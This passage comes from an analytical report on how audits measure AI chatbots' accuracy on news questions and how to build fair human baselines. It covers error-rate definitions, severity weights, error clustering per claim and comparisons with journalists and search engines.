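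Across all topics, about 30% of answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. These rates give every error the same weight. Gemini put the rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67% when the approved average was about 22%. That error could badly mislead somebody choosing a plan, but it would count the same as a share price that was off by a few dollars.

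The marking also adds uncertainty. Suppose the judges' 14% disagreement with the experts applied to their verdicts on accuracy. Instead of the measured 30%, the true rate would be 16% if every disagreement were a false alarm and 44% if every one were a missed error. The judges' mistakes surely cancel out to some extent, but ChatGPT's 9% rate is smaller than the disagreement.

States United's *AI and Elections* describes a simpler test before the same midterms, in which the organisation's researchers asked ChatGPT and Google AI common voter questions. They found the answers incomplete and inconsistent. They also found that accuracy was improving, which voters would be unlikely to infer from Forum AI's headline alone.

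Some audits use only questions about claims the auditor already knows to be false. In one by NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sites for reliability, ten leading chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

Over the same year, the share of questions that the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as the EBU's audit notes. If every response either repeated the claim, declined to answer or rejected the claim, the share that rejected it rose from 51% to 65%. The chatbots gave more false answers and more correct ones because they had stopped refusing. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers still rose, from about 26% to 35%. Whether the chatbots got better depends on how bad one thinks a refusal is.

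NewsGuard also supplied the material for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026). The test used 30 questions, a neutral one and a leading one for each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July, researchers put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with internet access, and NPR graded the answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks.

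An answer counted as a debunk if it challenged the false story at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. NPR checked the gist of each answer rather than every sentence, so an answer with a wrong date could still pass. Google objected that such questions are "rare" and don't represent normal use. The objection is fair if the results are used as a general error rate, but NPR was asking specifically about propaganda.

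*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is the only one of these reports designed around repeating questions daily. The charity's staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The chatbots were probably Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the five that TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* listed that month in a report on what appears to be the same test.

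Full Fact calls the overall picture "mixed" and does not lead with a single error rate. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and some presented outdated figures as current. The daily repetition also shows a weakness in the other audits. If a chatbot can be wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, the result of asking once depends partly on chance. This effect averages out over thousands of answers but may not over NPR's 30 questions.

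### How far the test moves the figure

| Audit | Task | What counts as failure | Failure rate | Non-AI comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Common questions about the news | A significant issue of any kind | 45% | None |
| CJR | Identify an article from an excerpt | Wrong details of the article | Over 60% | Google, used to choose the excerpts |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Five-option questions on same-day news | Wrong option | 12% | None |
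| Forum AI | Prompts about US elections | Factual error, partisan lean or poor source | 90% | None reported |
| NewsGuard | Questions about false claims | Repeating the claim | 35% | None |
| NPR | Questions about state propaganda | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% | Search engines |

The tests and the chatbots both change from row to row, so the table can't show which matters more. Better evidence comes from researchers who changed one feature of a test and left the rest alone. On 6 April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues ran one day's questions on the same models with and without the answer options. The error rate was 13% with the options and between 29% and 30% without them, depending on which of three AI judges marked the answers.

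The same team also added a single false detail to questions from the US & Canada set. Four models that had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions then scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). An auditor could therefore make GPT-5 look accurate or inaccurate on the same news stories by choosing which kind of question to ask.

Changing the definition of failure has a similar effect, even on the same data. When only accuracy problems count as failures, the EBU's rate falls from 45% to 20%, and Forum AI's falls from 90% to 36%.

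The ranking of chatbots also changes with the test. GPT-5 came fifth of six in the Stanford audit, while ChatGPT made by far the fewest factual errors in Forum AI's. Grok ranked higher in the Stanford audit than in Forum AI's. New versions may explain part of this, since Forum AI tested the later GPT-5.5. But the Stanford audit's multiple-choice questions tested whether a chatbot could find one fact, while Forum AI's judges could mark down an answer for any wrong detail. A chatbot that finds the right fact but adds unreliable commentary would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

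All this makes it hard to identify trends by comparing audits. Forum AI didn't ask chatbots to identify articles from excerpts, as the Tow Center did, so its results can't show whether chatbots have improved at that task. The Next Web nevertheless wrote that the Tow Center's numbers "have not improved" and cited the Forum AI study as confirmation.

The audits also differ on how often Gemini gave sources. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no direct source in 42% of its answers to the EBU's questions, while Gemini 3 Flash gave at least one link in 98% of its answers in the Stanford audit. Google may have fixed the fault that raised the EBU's headline figure, or Gemini may have given more links because the Stanford team told the models to cite their sources.

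None of the model versions named in these audits is still the latest. By December 2026 the leading public models were GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. The old scores are still useful evidence of how such tests work, but poor evidence of what a chatbot will get wrong today.

### What people would score

NPR came closest to a non-AI baseline by also running its 30 questions through Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the false story uncritically. For this comparison, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the story at all. Chatbots failed less often than search pages, while the AI summaries that some search engines place above their results failed more often.

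People using those search pages could have done worse or better than the pages themselves. A page passed if even one of its ten links was sound, and a reader might click on one of the other nine. But many readers would distrust a site they had never heard of, or would already know who had shelled the monastery.

NPR quotes a guess about how well people would do. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington who has tested search tools extensively, said that a teacher whose students got three-quarters of such questions right with a traditional search engine "would be ecstatic". He may well be right, but NPR did not test any students on the questions.

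Other researchers have compared the political knowledge of people who use AI with that of people who don't. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that people learned about as much from a chatbot as from searching the web themselves. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that about one in eight British voters used chatbots for political information around the 2024 election, with little evidence that this made them less informed. How much people learn may matter more to a voter than an error rate, but it can't replace one, because the study compares what people knew afterwards, not how many mistakes were in what they had read, and people can learn plenty from an answer that contains a wrong date.

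In these audits, people wrote the questions, marked the answers and wrote the articles behind the answer key. The published figures don't include a score for people answering the same questions under the same marking scheme. That score is hard to guess, and it would probably vary by question as much as the assistants' scores did. Almost anyone with a search engine could find out how many countries were hosting the World Cup. But when the assistants were asked "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", journalists found a significant problem other than sourcing in 40% of the answers. They might have found such problems nearly as often in answers written by a panel of reporters.

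## Choosing whose work the AI is compared with

The right human to compare an AI system with is whoever would do the job without it. For a newsroom considering an AI assistant, that is the staff member who does the work now. For a reader considering a chatbot, it is whoever or whatever she would consult instead. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that people concerned about propaganda in AI answers should compare them with existing search tools, which were never neutral either.

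What a reader would use instead of AI depends on the question. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews with twenty people about using AI to find news. All twenty preferred it to going directly to a publisher, but they used it to orient themselves and still relied on authoritative outlets for high-stakes stories. So the appropriate baseline for the same person may differ between questions about the World Cup and questions about an election. For idle questions, the alternative is often not to ask, in which case the baseline is whatever the reader already believes.

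### Six candidates

Published, edited articles are what newspaper readers get, and researchers can easily collect thousands of them. They suit the question of whether a chatbot is as reliable as the paper. But they are a selected sample, because newsrooms have already removed errors from them. At *Der Spiegel*, which CJR says probably has the world's largest fact-checking operation, checkers made 1,153 corrections to a single issue, according to a 2008 University of Hamburg paper cited by Digiday. Some of those presumably made small improvements rather than fixing errors. The *New Yorker* writer Helfand admits in *Vaunted*, his article about the magazine's fact-checkers, that he handed it in with 79 errors.

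Newsrooms also usually drop stories they can't confirm, while a chatbot will answer almost anything. Both kinds of selection make the comparison harder on the AI, but how much harder depends on the newspaper, since publication no longer guarantees much editing. In the Center for Journalism Ethics' *As copy desks vanish, 'the stakes are higher' for newsrooms*, a former *Tribune* journalist recalls copy editing disappearing because there weren't enough people to do it.

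A reporter's unedited draft is a closer match for a raw AI answer, because nobody has checked either. It is the right comparison for an editor who wants to know whether AI could write first drafts. It probably makes the AI look a little better than it should, because reporters may take less care when they know somebody will check their drafts. Helfand, for example, might have looked up how to spell Colombia if he hadn't had a fact-checker.

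A journalist answering a question under a time limit does almost exactly what a chatbot does, so both can take the same test. But few journalists do this for a living, and the result depends heavily on how much time they are given. Digiday reports that when *Der Spiegel*'s checkers have only about half an hour before an article goes online, they concentrate on names, dates, quotations and whether the sources are trustworthy. A journalist with ten minutes would have to skip some of those checks.

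For most people who ask chatbots about the news, the best human comparison is an ordinary person with a search engine. Several experiments have compared the two, though they mostly measured what people learned or chose, not how many errors they made. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* found that people learned about equally well either way, but chatbot users were slightly faster, taking about 18 minutes instead of 20. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, also found little difference between ChatGPT and Google, though people who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help.

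Chatbots and search don't always perform equally well. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people choosing between products did about as well with either tool when the AI's information was right, but relied on the AI too much when it was wrong. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people looking for live events did worse and took longer with chat alone than with ordinary search filters. The filters showed what was available, which people using chat had to guess.

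Search baselines are also getting difficult to keep human. Google put an AI summary above the results for 27 of NPR's 30 queries, and its users can't opt out. Researchers can remove the summaries, but then they measure a way of searching that fewer and fewer people use. If they leave the summaries in, they compare AI with a mixture of people and AI. Researchers who can afford it should test one group with summaries and one without. Those who can afford only one group should keep the summaries if their readers see them when they search.

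An encyclopedia or other reference work is the baseline for someone deciding whether to ask an AI or look something up. It is a demanding baseline on settled facts, because editors have had years to correct it, but it may not cover this morning's news. Ash, Galletta and Opocher made a similar comparison with California voters around the November 2024 referendums. Some voters used a digital voter guide, and others used BallotBot, a chatbot with access to official voter guide information. BallotBot improved people's answers to in-depth questions. Both groups drew on much the same material, so the chatbot's advantage probably came from its format rather than better sources.

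A specialist is usually the most demanding baseline. It suits readers who would have asked one, and companies that advertise expert-level answers. But few people can consult an expert on both disposable vapes and the Myanmar earthquake, and a specialist outside her field is no better placed than any well-educated person with a search engine. Specialists also make mistakes. *Beyond compliance* (2026) examined 1,555 corrections that European fact-checkers had published to their own work.

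### The average, the typical and the best

A study then has to turn many people's results into one figure. Suppose ten reporters each write 100 statements. Nine get two wrong and the tenth gets thirty wrong. The mean is 4.8 errors per 100 statements, but the median is only two. A broadcaster should use the mean, because its audience hears the careless reporter's bulletins as well. The median better describes what an ordinary reporter can do.

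Comparing AI with the best human makes sense when the claim is that AI has overtaken everybody. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, point out that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had to play Garry Kasparov, while researchers testing language systems often estimated their "human baseline" only vaguely. But the best score in a group is partly due to luck. If twenty people each have a 90% chance of getting any question right, the top scorer on a fifty-question test will get about 97% on average, despite being no better than the other nineteen. Researchers can correct for this by picking the best person on one set of questions and measuring her on another.

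A baseline can also be a committee without looking like one. *SuperGLUE* (2019), a set of language tests for AI, paid crowd workers to answer sample questions and took the majority vote of five as the human answer. It had also excluded workers who scored below the median in training. If each worker is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

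10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

Voting would cut the error rate from 20% to 6% without making anyone more accurate. The real gain is smaller because people tend to get the same questions wrong, but a reader who wants to know how she would do alone still needs the individual scores.

### Matching the conditions

A comparison can be unfair to either side. Comparing an edited article with a raw AI answer is unfair to the AI, and people often make this mistake because they think of human work at its best. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* finds this bias in criticism of AI.

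The opposite mistake is to compare a tuned AI system with a weak human baseline. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) discusses a study in which raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions good or very good, against 22% of the answers doctors had written to strangers on Reddit. Declerck and colleagues report that the human baseline for one SuperGLUE test came from crowd workers earning an average of $3.60 an hour. On a different SuperGLUE test, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, people scored 93.6% and the best AI system scored 96%. That system had been trained for the task, while ChatGPT, which hadn't, scored 85% in early 2023.

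How far to equalise conditions depends on the purpose. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes what a system knows from what it manages to show in a test. Babies, for example, drop their toys because of poor motor control, not because they expect the toys to float. Firestone therefore recommends putting human-like limits on machines, machine-like limits on people, or adapting the task to each. This is good advice for comparing minds, but a reader choosing a news source gets its performance, limits included. A study for her should remove the handicaps that the test itself creates and keep those that come with normal use.

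Fatigue is usually a handicap that the test creates. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, note that people tire over many trials and algorithms don't. A person answering thirty news questions in one sitting will probably be sloppier by the end, though no reader asks thirty questions in a row. Short sessions would help, and giving each person the questions in a different order would keep fatigue from always affecting the same ones.

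Researchers should give people the time they would normally have for the task, rather than limit them to eight seconds because a chatbot answers that fast. They should still record how long each person took, since speed is part of what a chatbot offers.

Giving both the AI and the human web access isn't enough to make the comparison fair. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes a *Wired* test in which some AI platforms gave wildly inaccurate answers about the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Testers who force a chatbot to search may be measuring a better product than the one readers use.

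The language of the human comparison group also matters. When Suzgun and colleagues asked chatbots about the news in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. People who read Hindi newspapers might have done much better on those questions, but a comparison with English speakers would not show this.

The AI and the people it is compared with should also answer in the same format. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added expert scores to Google's published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on six chemistry and biology tests. Gemini beat the experts on three and was plausibly level on the others, which Google's own comparison with older Gemini models could not show. But on one of the six, the experts had to find every correct option, while Gemini had the easier task of picking one. OpenAI's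 o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick one option, but 35% and 44% when they had to find every correct one.

Allowing "I don't know" as an answer can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose a person answers 60 of 100 questions and gets six wrong, while a chatbot answers all 100 and gets twelve wrong. The chatbot is wrong twice as often per question asked (12% against 6%) but only slightly more often per answer given (12% against 10%), and it gives far more correct answers (88 against 54). A study should give both sides the same permission to decline and report all three figures.

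### One assistant, two baselines

A broadcaster that wants an AI assistant to write its hourly news bulletins needs a different human baseline from a reader who wants to use the same assistant instead of searching the web.

| Condition | Broadcaster | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| People | Staff who write the bulletins now | People with similar search skills |
| Time | The usual deadline | As long as they would normally spend |
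| Sources | Agency reports, the archive and the web | The open web |
| Language | The language of the bulletin | The language the reader searches in |
| Length | A full bulletin | A short answer |
| Not knowing | Either side may drop an item | Either side may decline to answer |
| Editor's check | On both sides | On neither |

In an invented example, the assistant makes four errors per 100 statements, and people searching for themselves make eight. The reader would halve her errors by switching to the assistant. The broadcaster's writers make five in their drafts, and an editor reduces that to one. If the broadcaster replaced both the writers and the editor with the assistant, its bulletins would contain four times as many errors.

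Keeping the editor might not be enough. She catches four in five of her colleagues' errors, partly because she knows what they tend to get wrong. If she caught only half of the assistant's, the finished bulletins would contain two errors per 100 statements instead of one, even though the assistant's drafts had fewer errors than the staff's. The broadcaster therefore has to compare the edited bulletins rather than the drafts.

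### What to report about the people

Earlier studies have often left out the details needed to judge comparisons between AI and people. Cowley and colleagues describe one that claimed better-than-human image classification based on a single human annotator. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has a more useful list of what to report than most. It asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and their scores with a margin of uncertainty. It also asks for any difference between their test and the AI's, such as experts answering only questions in their own field, and for how long people had, how long they took, what resources they could use, and what motivated them to do well. Its made-up example offers experts $200 an hour with bonuses for high scores.

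Declerck and colleagues suggest also reporting each person's individual answers, so that readers who dislike the chosen average can calculate the median, the best score or a majority vote themselves.

Developers have less incentive to motivate the human participants in a test of news accuracy than in a biosecurity test. STREAM warns that poorly motivated experts can make an AI model look more dangerous than it is, which gives developers a reason to get the best out of them. In a test of news accuracy, poorly motivated people make the AI look better. A company testing its own news assistant would gain from this, so outsiders have more reason to ask what it paid the participants.

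When a study has no human arm, STREAM calls for reporting another reference point and the main uncertainties about using it. For news assistants, this could be a search engine or last year's version of the same assistant. Last year's version is easier to use but less informative, because an assistant can improve every year and still be worse than the search engine it replaces.

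## Counting errors on the same scale

Newspaper stories are usually several times as long as chatbot answers, so comparing the share of stories with errors to the share of answers with errors favours the chatbot. The obvious remedy is to count errors per claim, where a claim is a single checkable statement such as "the fire started at 9 p.m."

### From stories to claims

The earlier formula for independent errors, E = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, turns the error rate per claim, p, into the share E of n-claim texts with at least one error. Solving it for p gives

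p = 1 − (1 − E)^(1/n).

Maier's sources found at least one error in 61% of stories. They didn't count the claims, but if each story had 40, the error rate per claim, p, would be 1 − 0.39^(1/40), or about 2.3%. A chatbot with the same p would make an error in about 21% of its ten-claim answers, since 1 − 0.977^10 ≈ 0.21. It would seem to make errors about a third as often as the newspapers, even though its error rate per claim was the same.

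The result depends heavily on the assumed 40, or more exactly on how many times longer the story is than the answer.

| Claims per story | Errors per 100 claims | Ten-claim answers with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.6 | 38% |
| 40 | 2.3 | 21% |
| 80 | 1.2 | 11% |

Researchers should therefore count the claims in a sample of both kinds of text, which takes much less work than checking them. They should also convert the figure for factual errors alone. Maier's 48% gives 1.6 errors per 100 claims and an error in 15% of ten-claim answers, again assuming 40 claims per story.

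Independence means that one wrong claim doesn't make any other claim in the text more likely to be wrong. The formula also assumes that every story is equally prone to error. Neither assumption is realistic. Porlezza and colleagues report that when American and Swiss sources explained the errors they had found, they most often said the reporter hadn't understood the subject. A reporter who has misunderstood a zoning law will probably get several things about it wrong.

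Counts of individual errors show the effect. Slate reports these counts for ten newspapers in a related study by Maier. Sources reviewed about 2,480 stories and found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 of them, or 1.05 errors per story overall. For texts with many claims and few errors, the formula is approximately 1 − e^(−m), where m is the average number of errors per text, so independent errors would have affected about 65% of the stories. The actual share was 49%, and the flawed stories averaged just over two errors each. The figures Stray reproduces for all errors have a similar gap. At 1.36 errors per story, independent errors would have affected 74% of stories, but sources reported errors in 61%.

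Because of this clustering, estimating the error rate per claim from the share of stories with errors gives too low a figure. At 40 claims per story, the 49% share implies 1.7 errors per 100 claims, while the average of 1.05 errors per story gives 2.6. At those rates, about 16% and 23% of ten-claim answers, respectively, would contain an error. If the clustering arises only because some stories are more error-prone than others, the correct share is between 16% and 23%.

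AI errors cluster too, perhaps more strongly. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM (a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads) about the legal fight over banning TikTok. They supplied up to 300 documents, nearly all news articles and legal papers. One of the researchers then checked each sentence of the answers for hallucinations, meaning statements that the documents didn't support.

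Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one. The paper's averages imply about 36 hallucinations in total, or 0.9 per answer. Independent errors at that rate would have affected 59% of the answers, about twice the actual 30%. Most of the clustering came from Gemini, which averaged four hallucinations per flawed answer, against 1.5 for ChatGPT. (Hagar and colleagues give ChatGPT's score as 6 of 15 and Gemini's as 4 of 10, but ChatGPT was the tool that answered only ten queries, so they have probably swapped the two.)

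If two writers make the same number of errors across the same number of texts, the one whose errors are concentrated in a few texts will have a smaller share of texts with at least one error. Studies should report both this share and the number of errors per 100 claims.

Writers can easily slip from one unit to another. Hagar and colleagues rated 50% of the hallucinations as moderate and 14% as alarming, then wrote that 64% of the flawed answers contained inaccuracies or tangents. The 64% is a share of hallucinations and can't be a share of twelve answers, since seven would be 58% and eight would be 67%.

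Counting claims also requires a rule for dividing sentences into claims. ChatGPT told a BBC tester that Shropshire and parts of Dorset had set up bird flu prevention zones, where poultry had to be kept indoors. All of England was in a prevention zone at the time, but Shropshire had no order to keep birds indoors. The whole sentence would count as one error, but raters who count claims would mark ChatGPT right about the zones and wrong about keeping poultry indoors. They would also have to decide whether naming two counties implied that the rest of England was exempt. The same people should divide up the human and AI texts, using a rule they fixed in advance.

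One weakness of a rate per claim is that padding lowers it. A chatbot that adds five safe statements about where Myanmar is to an answer with a wrong death toll will lower its error rate without helping anyone. When the chatbot and the people it is compared with answer the same questions, the study can also report how often each got the main point wrong, which padding can't change.

### Two rates of 48%

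An error rate also depends on how serious a mistake must be to count. The EBU's journalists rated the 2,709 AI answers for general factual accuracy as follows.

| Rating | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant inaccuracies | 464 | 17% |
| Only minor inaccuracies | 840 | 31% |
| No inaccuracies | 1,364 | 50% |
| Don't know | 41 | 2% |

The EBU's published accuracy figure of 20% is higher than this 17% because it also includes significant problems with direct quotes. Adding minor inaccuracies gives the 48% that matches Maier's rate for factual errors.

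The match does not show whether assistants are as accurate as newspapers. The most obvious difference between the stories and the answers is length. If the stories had 40 claims and the answers had ten, and errors were independent, equal shares of stories and answers with errors would mean 1.6 errors per 100 claims in the newspapers and 6.3 in the AI answers, about four times as many.

The definitions of error also differ, since only Maier's 48% includes misquotations. The EBU's journalists found a minor or significant problem with direct quotes in 419 answers. Counting those answers would raise the AI figure to between 48% and 64%, depending on how many also had other inaccuracies. Excluding misquotations from Maier's figure instead would leave it between 27% and 48%. With either adjustment, the newspapers would probably have the lower error rate.

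Another difference unfairly favours the newspapers. The EBU's journalists were supposed to check the whole answer, but Maier's sources often couldn't check a whole story, so Maier probably missed a larger share of the errors. The thresholds for counting an error may also differ, because Maier's figure includes errors that sources rated 1 out of 7, and nobody knows whether an EBU journalist would have recorded mistakes that small.

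Raising the threshold for what counts as an error would help only if we could raise it for both studies. The AI figure drops from 48% to 17% when minor inaccuracies are excluded. The newspaper figure would drop too, but the published severity averages don't show how many stories contained at least one serious error. Comparing the AI's 17% with the newspapers' 48% would therefore be worse than comparing the two 48% rates.

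### Human slips and AI inventions

People and AI systems also make different kinds of mistakes, so a checklist designed for one can miss many of the other's. Misquotations and wrong headlines were the most common factual errors in the newspaper surveys. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, by researchers at the Japanese newspaper company Nikkei, gives a more detailed breakdown based on 234 corrections in Nikkei's morning and evening editions from 2020 to 2023.

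| Kind of error | Corrections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name or job title | 57 | Washington State for Oregon |
| Whole phrase wrong | 30 | Deloitte punished, instead of KPMG criticised |
| Wrong number of about the right size | 29 | 30 million yen for 35 million |
| Wrong date | 24 | June 2020 for June 2021 |
| Wrong character with the same sound | 23 | The wrong spelling of the surname Honda |
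| Related but wrong term | 18 | Sales for operating profit |
| Wrong number of digits | 15 | Two tons for 20,000 tons |
| Opposite term | 14 | Employment for unemployment |
| Wrong unit or period | 11 | Per barrel for per gallon |
| Other | 13 | A plan reported as already carried out |

Many of these are slips in typing or copying. Someone typing Japanese enters the sound of a word and picks the characters from a list, so a careless choice produces a different word or name that sounds the same. Errors in characters, digits and units made up 49 of the 234 corrections, or 21%. The researchers sorted 620 false AI answers from two existing collections and found one error of these three kinds.

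That contrast is probably real but somewhat exaggerated. One of the collections, with 375 of the answers, is in English, so it could hardly contain Japanese typing errors, and its makers deliberately induced the falsehoods. Neither collection consists of news. But errors in digits and units, which can occur in any language, account for 11% of the Nikkei corrections and almost none of the AI errors.

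When the AI systems got a number wrong, it usually had the right number of digits, and their wrong names were often of the right type, such as a different former prime minister. Mistakes like these are hard to notice. A reader who sees the heaviest person on record listed at 635 grams will realise that the unit should be kilograms, but may not notice the wrong prime minister. An AI error may therefore mislead more people than a human slip, even if both count as one factual error.

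The best catalogue of AI errors in news is the EBU's toolkit, which describes 38 ways in which assistants fail, with examples but no frequencies. Several involve inventing evidence. Asked why Birmingham's bin men had gone on strike, Perplexity made up a quote from the Unite union and another from the city council. It also changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" in a real quote. ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the EU's enlargement goals for 2040, though neither the article nor an EU policy by that name exists. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that when assistants invent links to its articles, readers may suspect it of deleting stories on sensitive topics.

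Assistants also present old facts as current. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, it described the 2024 election, although the country had voted again a month before it was asked. Newspapers can repeat old facts too, but a reporter who regularly covers a subject would usually know that the facts had changed.

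A less visible error is presenting someone's claim or opinion as fact. Copilot repeated the White House's explanation of how it had calculated its tariffs as fact, although several economists had disputed it. Hagar and colleagues found the same kind of error in all three tools they tested. For example, a tool turned a senator's opinion about TikTok into a general statement about its dangers. The tools also made confident but unsupported claims about the documents themselves, such as that an article was "written for a general audience". Invented names and wrong numbers were rare. Almost none of the hallucinations fitted the specific categories in the researchers' initial taxonomy, so they had to label most of them "miscellaneous".

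A count of factual errors could miss most of this. If the senator is right about TikTok, the statement is true, but without attribution it would still be unfaithful in a summary of the hearing. The newspaper surveys had a box for distorted quotes but none for missing attributions or invented links. No newspaper checklist would have covered ChatGPT's response to a question in Ukrainian about why East Germany votes for the far-right AfD party, which was a guide to restaurants in Kyiv. On the other hand, none of the EBU's 38 failure modes is specifically about spelling or units.

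A fair study needs to check both humans and AI against one combined list of error types, including those that seem to belong to only one side. Reporters sometimes drop an attribution, and an assistant can get a unit wrong. Unless the study looks for these errors on both sides, it can't show how much rarer they are on one of them.

### Errors copied and errors added

Some errors in a text come from its source, and the writer adds others. Both kinds misinform the reader, but the difference matters a great deal to an editor or developer, because a more careful writer would avoid adding errors but might still copy those in the source.

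Breiden studied how German news agencies used press releases in 2002, including the errors that passed from the releases into agency reports. According to Porlezza and colleagues, most of the agencies' factual errors were already in the releases. But *Getting the Facts Straight in a Digital Era* (Porlezza and Russ-Mohl, 2012) quotes a summary of the same study in which errors from sources, errors in processing and errors in the agencies' own research "occurred in equal proportions", which would make the inherited share about a third. The quotation is probably more reliable, because the other account is a one-sentence paraphrase. Breiden judged the agencies' handling of the material accurate on the whole.

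In a study published in 1999, Baerns then looked at what newspapers did with agency news. About 90% of the agency news was correct. According to Porlezza, Russ-Mohl and Zanichelli (2011), in *Die doppelte Schwachstelle*, newspapers passed on the errors in the rest without asking questions or doing their own research. The title of Baerns's study refers to a German official review of the risks of "third-generation" contraceptive pills, so the 90% figure may be specific to one complicated medical story.

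The source surveys provide little evidence about inherited errors. Respondents attributed errors to misinformation from a source in about 1% of American stories and 2% of Swiss ones, but the respondents were themselves the sources, and few people volunteer that they misled a reporter. The surveys also left out agency copy.

AI assistants that rely on news articles inherit the errors in them and can add their own. Suppose a share h of the claims in the articles is wrong, and the assistant garbles a share a of the claims it repeats. If a garbled claim is always wrong, the share of wrong claims in its answers is

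1 − (1 − h)(1 − a),

which is close to h + a when both are small. With h at 2% and a at 1%, the assistant's error rate is about 3%. It adds errors at only half the rate of the journalists, yet its readers get more errors than they would from the articles. To do better than its sources, an assistant has to catch some of their mistakes, for example by comparing several articles. In this example it would need to catch about half of them to draw level.

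The origin of an error isn't always clear. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as calling Donald Trump's tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had actually said "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several outlets had written that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, quoting only that one word. Radio-Canada's journalist thought ChatGPT had probably got its version from them. If so, the outlets quoted Trudeau confusingly, but ChatGPT turned that into a misquotation and was mostly responsible for the error.

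Outdated facts need a separate rule. The BBC's article on the Oxford vaccine trial may have been accurate in 2006, but Copilot copied it nineteen years later without checking the date. Counting that as an inherited error would blame the reporter for changes that happened after publication. It makes more sense to call an error inherited only if the source was wrong when it was published, and to count outdated facts against whoever presented them as current.

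A study that gives people and an AI system the same documents can record whether each error was already in the documents. If people and the system find their own sources, every error should count in the main error rate, because choosing sources is part of the performance being measured. The study can still report errors that came from the sources separately.

### How much each error matters

A single error rate counts a misspelled street name the same as a false death toll. Severity weights avoid this by multiplying each error by a number that reflects how much it matters. They can also change whether humans or the AI score better. In this invented example, reporters and an AI assistant have each made 1,000 claims.

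| | Minor errors | Major errors | All errors | Score if a major error counts as five minor ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters | 20 | 2 | 22 | 30 |
| AI assistant | 10 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

The assistant makes fewer errors than the reporters, but more major ones. If a major error counts as w minor ones, the error scores are 20 + 2w for the reporters and 10 + 6w for the assistant. These are equal when w is 2.5, so anyone who thinks a major error is worse than two and a half minor ones should prefer the reporters.

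The EBU's data contain a real case of this. These are the shares of each assistant's answers with inaccuracies, leaving direct quotes aside.

| | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant inaccuracies | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Any inaccuracies | 51% | 45% | 50% | 46% |

Of the four, Gemini had the fewest answers with significant inaccuracies, but it ranked third on inaccuracies of any kind, where Copilot had the fewest. Each answered 675 questions. Gemini had 30 fewer answers with significant inaccuracies than Copilot and 62 more with only minor ones, so it ranks ahead of Copilot if a significantly inaccurate answer counts for more than about two slightly inaccurate ones. Chance may explain part of the reversal, because Copilot's lead on inaccuracies of any kind is slightly smaller than the sampling margin. Gemini's lead on significant inaccuracies is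 slightly larger than that margin.

There is no correct set of weights, partly because an error can matter more to one person than another. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court quashed Peter Sullivan's conviction, but the police had begun the new investigation while his appeal was under way. This mistake would matter little to most readers, but it makes the police look slower than they were, and the BBC's journalist called it "materially unfair" to them.

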